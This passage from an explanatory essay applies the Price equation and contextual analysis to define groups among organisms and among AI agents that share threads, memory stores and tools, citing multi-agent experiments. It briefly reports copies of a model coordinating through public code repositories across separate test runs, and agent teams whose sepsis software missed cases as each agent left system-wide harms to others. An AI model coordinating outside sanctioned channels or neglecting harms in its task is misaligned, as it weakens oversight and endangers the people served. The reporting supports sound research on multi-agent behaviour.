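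Bourrat and Clarke would judge the pairs in the ring differently. The interacting pairs meet Bourrat's conditions because partners affect each other and nobody else. But they have little individuality by Clarke's standard, because a selfish individual can out-reproduce its altruistic partner by five to one and nothing ensures that the pair's make-up carries over to the next generation. Much of this difference arises because Bourrat asks only about interaction, while Clarke also requires heritable differences between groups.

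Clarke's requirement that there be an actual mechanism is important because the size of the within-group term can mislead. Nothing restrains the members of the shifted pairs, but judged only by this term, those pairs (−0.125) would seem better policed than the interacting pairs (−0.5). Their term is small because a gain for altruism in one mixed pair partly cancels a larger loss in the other.

This requirement works best when a biologist can find a wall, an immune reaction or a single-celled stage. In a young biofilm, the mechanisms may be too weak or too unfamiliar to recognise. Bourrat suggests that compositional stability could help show whether a proposed boundary matches one that such mechanisms maintain. The two proposals could then be combined, using his test to indicate where a boundary lies and her mechanisms to explain what keeps it there.

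### Finding individuals by disturbing them

Another approach is to look for the boundaries automatically. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) start with repeated measurements of many variables, such as chemical concentrations or animal behaviours, and look for sets of variables whose past carries information about their future. They expect arbitrary sets to lack this property. Individuals defined this way can be nested and need not reproduce, and individuality is a matter of degree. The goal is a procedure that visitors to another planet could use with little knowledge of its life forms.

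*Which Structures Carry Information?* (2024) summarises the group's 2020 version. It describes a biologist adjusting the boundary until adding further processes no longer improves predictions of the system's future. This requires the joint probabilities of the system's and the environment's states over time. A single generation of offspring counts, like the one for the ring, would not be enough.

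Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, points out that two exact copies of an object contain the same information, so more data of this kind would not tell them apart. But disturbing one copy changes its future without necessarily changing the other's. Doubrovinski develops this idea for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state according to a fixed rule.

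In this account, a region of the grid transmits to a later region if a short program can locate the later region and if, for at least three quarters of the possible changes to the earlier region, the later one contains nearly all the information needed to identify the change. Two regions are separate if, for at least three quarters of the changes, the later one contains almost no information about the change. For one simple rule, Doubrovinski proves that a square pattern q cells wide splits into four separate individuals by step q.

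Doubrovinski also proves that two systems can go through the same sequence of states and still contain different individuals. Knowing only which disturbances make a difference is not always enough to identify the individuals either, because individuality depends on how much information about those disturbances gets through. The definitions rely on the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. No general procedure can compute that length, so a field biologist could not apply the definitions directly.

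In the ring, offspring counts cannot distinguish the real mixed pairs from the false ones that put 3 with 6 and 4 with 5, but changing one individual can. If a researcher turned individual 4 into an altruist, individual 3 would gain three offspring and individual 5 would gain none.

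## How to define groups among AI agents that share threads, tools and memories

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. Its operator, the person or company running it, can often make a selfish agent altruistic by editing its instructions, then run it again to see who gains. Biologists can seldom do this with animals. The operator may also have a log of every message and file the agent read. But an agent may exchange messages with one set of agents, share notes with another and use the same software as all of them, so the agents may not fall into separate groups even when the log is complete.

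### The individual and its copies

Grouping agents first requires defining a single agent. The most useful individual is the persistent agent, which is identified by its instructions, memory and tool access and lasts across many runs of the underlying model. A single run may last only minutes, which is too brief for it to leave copies. The model itself is too large a unit, because thousands of agents with different jobs may use the same one.

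A persistent agent's fitness is the number of its copies in the next period, counting the agent itself if it stays in use. If an operator reviews agents every month, an agent the operator deletes has a fitness of 0, one the operator keeps has a fitness of 1, and one the operator keeps and makes two copies of has a fitness of 3. The number of tasks an agent completes measures its performance, which affects fitness only if it influences which agents the operator keeps or copies.

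*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye et al., 2026) measured selection on agents of this kind. Twenty agents answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. They used the same model and differed only in their system prompts, or standing instructions. Nobody told them the rules or how they were doing. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced, and each replacement received a rewritten version of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. When wrong answers cost money, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When agents paid for each token (a word or piece of a word) they produced, they used about half as many, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

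Rewriting a prompt can also change the average trait without any selection. In a control condition, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, but with only ten runs the increase was not statistically significant. In the Price equation, systematic differences between a prompt and its rewritten copy belong in the transmission term. Without such a control, researchers could mistake the effects of rewriting for selection.

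These agents worked alone, so the experiment contained no groups. Yet if we divided the 20 agents at random into groups of four, 21% of the selection would count as between-group on average, according to the formula for random groups.

### How agents come to share things

Some agents share things because their developers want them to work together. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, an experiment that started with four agents. They had a common goal, memory files and their own virtual computers, and they could communicate through a group chat, email and Google Docs. A shared document can serve as a common memory even if each agent's memory file is private.

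Other agents work together only for a single job. On the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website, Anita Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which a primary agent splits a user's request into parts and delegates them to specialised agents, often built by different companies. OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol connect the agents. The AI company Anthropic reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must treat one another as distinct, long-lived peers.

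In a laboratory, researchers can control what agents share. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, built a system in which each agent has its own conversation with the model and cannot see the others' reasoning. Information passes between agents only through messages and files in a shared folder, so a researcher can list every channel.

Boundaries are less clear on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), it has over two million registered agents and divides its discussions into topical forums. Each forum could be treated as a group, but *MoltNet* (2026), which tracked 148,000 agents for a month, found that agents enforced their communities' norms across community boundaries. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) used a community-detection algorithm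 and found a few large communities with links between them. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) builds two networks from the platform's data, one of agents who participate together and one of who comments on whom. A researcher could therefore divide the same agents into different groups before choosing any measure of selection.

Agents can also create links that nobody planned. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in separate test runs coordinated through public code repositories.

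Agents that can read the same thread of messages don't necessarily influence one another. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), personal-assistant agents placed a group order or booking for several users, one of whom always had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In completed orders and bookings, the agent that finalised the purchase had been sent the request 94–99% of the time, depending on the model. But the request was in the text available to the model when it finalised the purchase only 47–67% of the time. The purchase met the request in 56–68% of cases when the request was in that text, compared with 19–36% when it was not.

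A team's membership list can also include agents that do nothing. In another of their experiments, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. An analysis that averages over the whole list might still find a group effect, as with the bystanders in the trios.

### Eight agents with two sets of partners

Suppose eight persistent agents differ in one trait. Agents with trait 1, the sharers, spend part of their time writing up their findings for others, and agents with trait 0 do not. The traits are in the same order as in the ring of eight. Agents 1 and 2 share a thread, as do 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. Agents 2 and 3 share a memory store (files that agents consult in later runs), as do 4 and 5, 6 and 7, and 8 and 1. All eight use the same search tool.

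Each agent would leave two copies by default. A sharer leaves one fewer, because writing takes time from the work its operator rewards. It adds three copies to its thread partner's total and one to its memory partner's. Fitness is therefore

W = 2 − z + 3 × (thread partner's trait) + 1 × (memory partner's trait)

| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
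| Thread partner | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Memory partner | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Copies W | 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The sharers leave 12 of the 28 copies, so their frequency falls from 50% to about 43%. The covariance between the trait and the number of copies is 12/8 − 3.5 × 0.5, or −0.25.

*From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies the two-level Price equation to institutions and AI governance. The table gives the results of this equation and of contextual analysis for the eight agents.

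| Grouping | Price, between groups | Price, within groups | Contextual, individual part | Contextual, group part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threads | +0.25 | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.75 |
| Memory stores | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| Search tool | 0 | −0.25 | no estimate | no estimate |
| Same thread and same memory store | −0.25 | 0 | no estimate | no estimate |

The thread pairs average 4.5, 4, 3 and 2.5 copies per agent, and pairs with more sharers do better on average. The memory pairs all average 3.5. An extra sharer in a memory pair loses one copy and its partner gains one, so the pair's total stays the same. Each memory pair also happens to gain three copies from help through threads. The Price equation therefore shows no selection between memory pairs, even though memory partners help each other.

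Grouping agents by use of the search tool puts all eight in one group, and so does linking them through chains of contact in threads and memory stores. Grouping only agents with exactly the same memberships gives eight groups of one, because no two agents share both a thread and a memory store.

The memory pairs are real, unlike the shifted pairs in the ring. If the operator turned agent 4 into a sharer, agent 3 would gain three copies and agent 5 would gain one. A researcher who counted only the threads because their effect was larger would leave out a quarter of the help each sharer provides.

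### A regression with several memberships

A regression can include both kinds of group instead of choosing between them. Let Z(thread) be the average trait in an agent's thread and Z(memory) the average trait among the agents using its memory store, in both cases including the agent itself. The regression

W = 2 − 5z + 6Z(thread) + 2Z(memory)

fits all eight fitness values exactly. Agent 4, for example, has z = 0 and an average of 0.5 in each of its pairs, so the formula gives 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 copies. Each pair's average is half the agent's own trait plus half its partner's. Substituting these halves into the formula turns −5z into −z and leaves the original benefits of 3 and 1.

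The −0.25 now splits into an individual part of −1.25, a thread part of +0.75 and a memory part of +0.25. The neighbour approach, which leaves the agent out of its own averages, estimates an individual effect of −1, a thread effect of 3 and a memory effect of 1. Its group parts are both zero because sharers here are no more likely than other agents to have sharers as partners. Using both thread and memory memberships therefore doesn't settle the dispute over whether to include an individual in its own group.

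The regression separates the two effects cleanly because the eight agents include every combination of own trait, thread partner's trait and memory partner's trait exactly once. Real agents that share a thread often share a memory store too. If every agent had the same partner in both, the two averages would be identical, and a researcher could estimate only the combined benefit of four copies.

A cross-classified model includes two different kinds of group, such as threads and memory stores. A multiple-membership model covers individuals that belong to several groups of the same kind, such as an agent active in several threads. The researcher gives each membership a weight, and an individual's weights usually add up to one. For example, if an agent reads 75% of its messages in a thread where everyone is a sharer and 25% in a thread where nobody is, the weighted average proportion of sharers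 across its threads is 0.75. These models usually also include a separate shift in the outcome for each group, because an easy task may make everyone in a thread look successful.

Choosing the weights is also a decision about group boundaries. A researcher could base them on messages read, time spent or the number of files used, and each choice could give a different group effect. The effects of sharing a thread and sharing a memory may also depend on each other. If agents that already share a thread learn little more from a common memory, the model needs an interaction term for sharing both.

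The model also has no single group level. In the example, the thread and memory parts add up to +1.0, but this sum combines two different ways of dividing the agents, so it does not measure selection between threads or between memory stores. The model can estimate how many copies an agent gains from each kind of partner, but not how much of the change came from successful groups outdoing less successful ones. A researcher who wants to estimate that has to choose one kind of group and accept that some of the help will cross its boundaries.

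### Copies of one model

Agents in the same thread may behave alike because they influence one another, or because they use the same model with similar instructions. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents with identical prompts that had to choose between two services, A and B, without seeing one another's choices. After they learned that A had completed a job, sometimes all nine chose A and left B idle. They would have completed more jobs on average with the best strategy of independent guessing. Each agent had chosen separately from the same prompt, though someone who saw only the choices might conclude that the agents were following one another.

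This causes two problems for a regression. First, if every thread contains copies of a single model, an agent's trait and its thread's average are nearly the same variable, as in the uniform zebra herds, and the regression cannot separate their effects. Second, if one model is better at the work, the agents in its threads will do well even if sharing a thread has no effect. Including the model as a separate variable solves the second problem only if some threads contain more than one model.

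Mixed groups can also reveal behaviour that uniform groups do not. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six agents each started with 40 units and contributed to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, a catastrophe could destroy their remaining savings. When all six were copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, almost every one contributed exactly two units per round, and the group always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed nothing in the last round, replaced one copy, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The uniform groups had succeeded because every copy followed the same rule, which left no margin for a partner that contributed less.

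If the four sharers in the eight-agent example all used one model and the other four agents used another, grouping by model would be the same as grouping by type. The Price equation would then attribute the whole −0.25 to selection between groups. That would be a reasonable way to describe competition between the two models, but it would not show that copies of a model help one another.

### Randomising who shares what

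An operator can randomly assign agents to threads and, independently, to memory stores. This tends to break up the usual overlap between the agents that share a thread and those that share a memory store. The operator can also start every arrangement from the same state, with identical instructions and files, which a biologist cannot do with a herd of deer. The operator can then observe nearly identical agents repeatedly, with different partners in separate runs.

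Paliskara and colleagues made a similar comparison between whole teams. In one experiment, researchers' agents shared an overnight token budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams using Claude Opus 5 completed work worth 30% of the best possible value when the agents could message one another and 7% when they could not. A single agent that served all the researchers achieved 64%. The comparison between the two team conditions isolates the effect of messaging, but the comparison with the single agent also changes the number of agents.

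Messaging had the opposite effect in a simulated clinic, where each patient's agent tried to obtain an urgent appointment. An attempt succeeded if the patient received an appointment in time and the agent found a new one for the patient it displaced. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without messages and 69.5% with them. Agents in the clinic shared patient notes, so they could exchange information without a thread. Losing a thread may therefore matter less where agents share a memory store, though the two tasks differed in many other ways.

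Srinivasan and colleagues varied the links and responsibilities within a team. A manager agent and eight coding agents had to write software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The agents had instructions to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit, although no program could do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's software was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6.

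Adding a group chat helped some models but did not reliably close the gap. Naming one coder as safety lead worked better, and the most reliable method combined a lead with a written safety specification. Across the models, a lead raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. This increase fell to six points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. They conclude that much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent kept to its own task and left system-wide problems to others.

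All nine agents shared the same folder in every version of the team, so grouping them by folder would have produced the same boundary each time, despite large differences in what the teams did. A new task on the same data or a different kind of task can also change the result. In a second experiment with a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

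Neither study measured selection. A program that misses sepsis cases is the work of a whole team, and the researchers did not then copy some agents more than others. One could estimate selection between teams if an operator kept the best ones, but estimating selection within teams would require counting each agent's copies. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, also studied behaviour rather than selection. They found that interaction can magnify or reverse individual models' preferences, and that these effects do not change in proportion to group size. An effect measured in pairs may therefore be a poor guide to larger groups.

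Randomisation can also change the behaviour being measured, because an agent may respond to being told which group it is in. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which agents favoured members of their own group even when the groups were only arbitrary labels, but also discusses reasons to doubt this interpretation. An operator who wants to measure the effect of a shared thread should therefore avoid giving the agents that share it a team name.

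### When the operator copies something other than the team

Groups that interact need not be groups that reproduce, and with AI agents the operator often decides whether the two coincide. Suppose the numbers in the eight-agent example are completed tasks instead of copies, and the operator has yet to choose what to copy:

- If the operator copies individual agents in proportion to their tasks, the sharers fall from 50% to 43%.
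- If the operator keeps the two thread pairs that completed the most tasks and duplicates each, the new population comes from agents 1 to 4, and sharers rise to 75%.
- If the operator compares memory pairs, all four have completed seven tasks, so there is no reason to prefer any of them, and sharers stay at 50%.

The operator's choice of what to compare changes the population, unlike a choice between two partitions on paper. To explain the result, a researcher has to know which comparison the operator made.

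An operator may also copy only part of an agent. Suppose the operator keeps all eight agents but pastes agent 1's notes into agent 7's memory, which turns agent 7 into a sharer. The proportion of sharers rises from 50% to 62.5%, although each agent has a fitness of 1 and so the covariance is zero. If persistent agents are the individuals, the whole increase belongs in the transmission term. A researcher studying how the notes spread should count copies of the notes instead. If a company replaces the model behind all eight agents, their traits may also change without any selection among them.

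Experiments with evolving agents differ in what they copy. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), agents took turns giving resources to one another. The better-performing half survived each generation, and new agents learned from the survivors' strategies. Because an agent's score could depend on whom it met and when, each generation played the game twice, and selection used the average score. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* copied and modified strategy prompts among 50 agents for 100 generations. The agents interacted on several kinds of network, and the stability of cooperation depended heavily on the network's structure.

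*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varied group size in a simulation of 512 users. Each user chose one of three models and one of two attitudes, Collective or Selfish, and the model wrote a strategy to match the attitude. Users then tended to copy the model and attitude of others who had earned more. For each combination of game and group size, the table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in 100 simulations. Welfare runs from 0%, the lowest possible total payoff, to 100%, the highest.

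| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection helped Collective users in two of the games when groups were small. Small random groups vary more in their make-up, so some consist entirely of Collective users and can do especially well. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the change came from group selection, and group size also affects how much an agent loses by cooperating. In the public goods game, a contributor gives up one unit, and the group shares two units equally. In a group of four, the contributor gets back half a unit, for a net loss of 0.5. In a group of 64, the net loss is almost 0.97.

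The Price equation can help test their explanation. Suppose players either always or never contribute. In random groups of four, the between-group term would be about +0.25 times the variance of the trait and the within-group term about −0.75 times the variance, so contributing would still decline. Random differences between groups therefore cannot by themselves explain why so many Collective users remained. Many of their strategies contributed only when enough others had done so, so groups with several of these strategies may have had an advantage like that of Tit-for-Tat pairs. The results also depended on how strongly users preferred to copy higher earners. Each user's payoff came from four games in different groups, so a full analysis would need a model in which each user belongs to several groups.

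Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their contribution game to simulate selection among models. Everyone in a game faces the same catastrophe, so an agent that contributes less than another can expect to keep more. When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least relative to its companions. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, the groups that selection produced reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model chosen at random. In a population of 30 with randomly drawn groups, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

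When there is only one group, a model can succeed only by doing better than its companions. In a larger population, agents in successful groups can also do better than agents elsewhere. The change in outcome therefore fits a group-selection explanation, but Huynh and colleagues point out that population size also affects the mix of models in each group and how a new model spreads, so the comparison does not isolate selection between groups. They also cite a 2026 study by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues, in which prompts became uncooperative under individual selection but stayed cooperative under group selection.

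The designer of an experiment can also build groups into the rule for copying. *When groups attract* (2026) compares populations in which agents imitate successful individuals, members of successful groups, or both. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes learning algorithms that divide a population into groups, and others that replace weak agents with clones of strong ones. When a program compares whole groups to select what is copied, its code specifies the groups used in that selection. The code is better evidence for a boundary than most biologists have, though members of such a group may still have no effect on one another.

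### Choosing and reporting a partition

A researcher could estimate group selection among AI agents using the steps below, preferably completing the first five before checking which agents left the most copies.

1. State what counts as one individual and what the operator copies. If the operator copies prompts, memory files or whole teams, count those separately from persistent agents.
2. Define fitness as a number of copies over a fixed period, and decide whether an agent that stays in use counts as one of its own copies. Name the trait, and check how much it changes when agents are copied without selection.
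3. List the threads, memory stores and tools that each agent can use. Then use the logs to find out which messages and files it actually read and which other agents' work it changed.
4. Record which model each agent uses. Run copies of the same model separately to see how alike they are without contact, and include some mixed groups.
5. Where possible, randomise each kind of sharing separately, and change the trait of one agent at a time. Check whether agents outside the proposed group are affected.
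6. If the effects stay inside separate sets of agents, use the smallest such sets as the partition. If they overlap, estimate the effect of each kind of sharing in a regression with several memberships.
7. Publish the membership list or the weights, the total change and the method used to split it. Repeat the analysis with at least one other reasonable grouping, and report any change of sign.

Some questions about group selection may still have no single answer after the sixth step. For the eight agents, a researcher could report that being a sharer reduces an agent's own copies by one, adds three to its thread partner's and adds one to its memory partner's. The total covariance is −0.25. The Price between-group term is +0.25 when the groups are threads and 0 when they are memory stores. The report should give both between-group terms, because sharers help agents outside their own group under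 either grouping.
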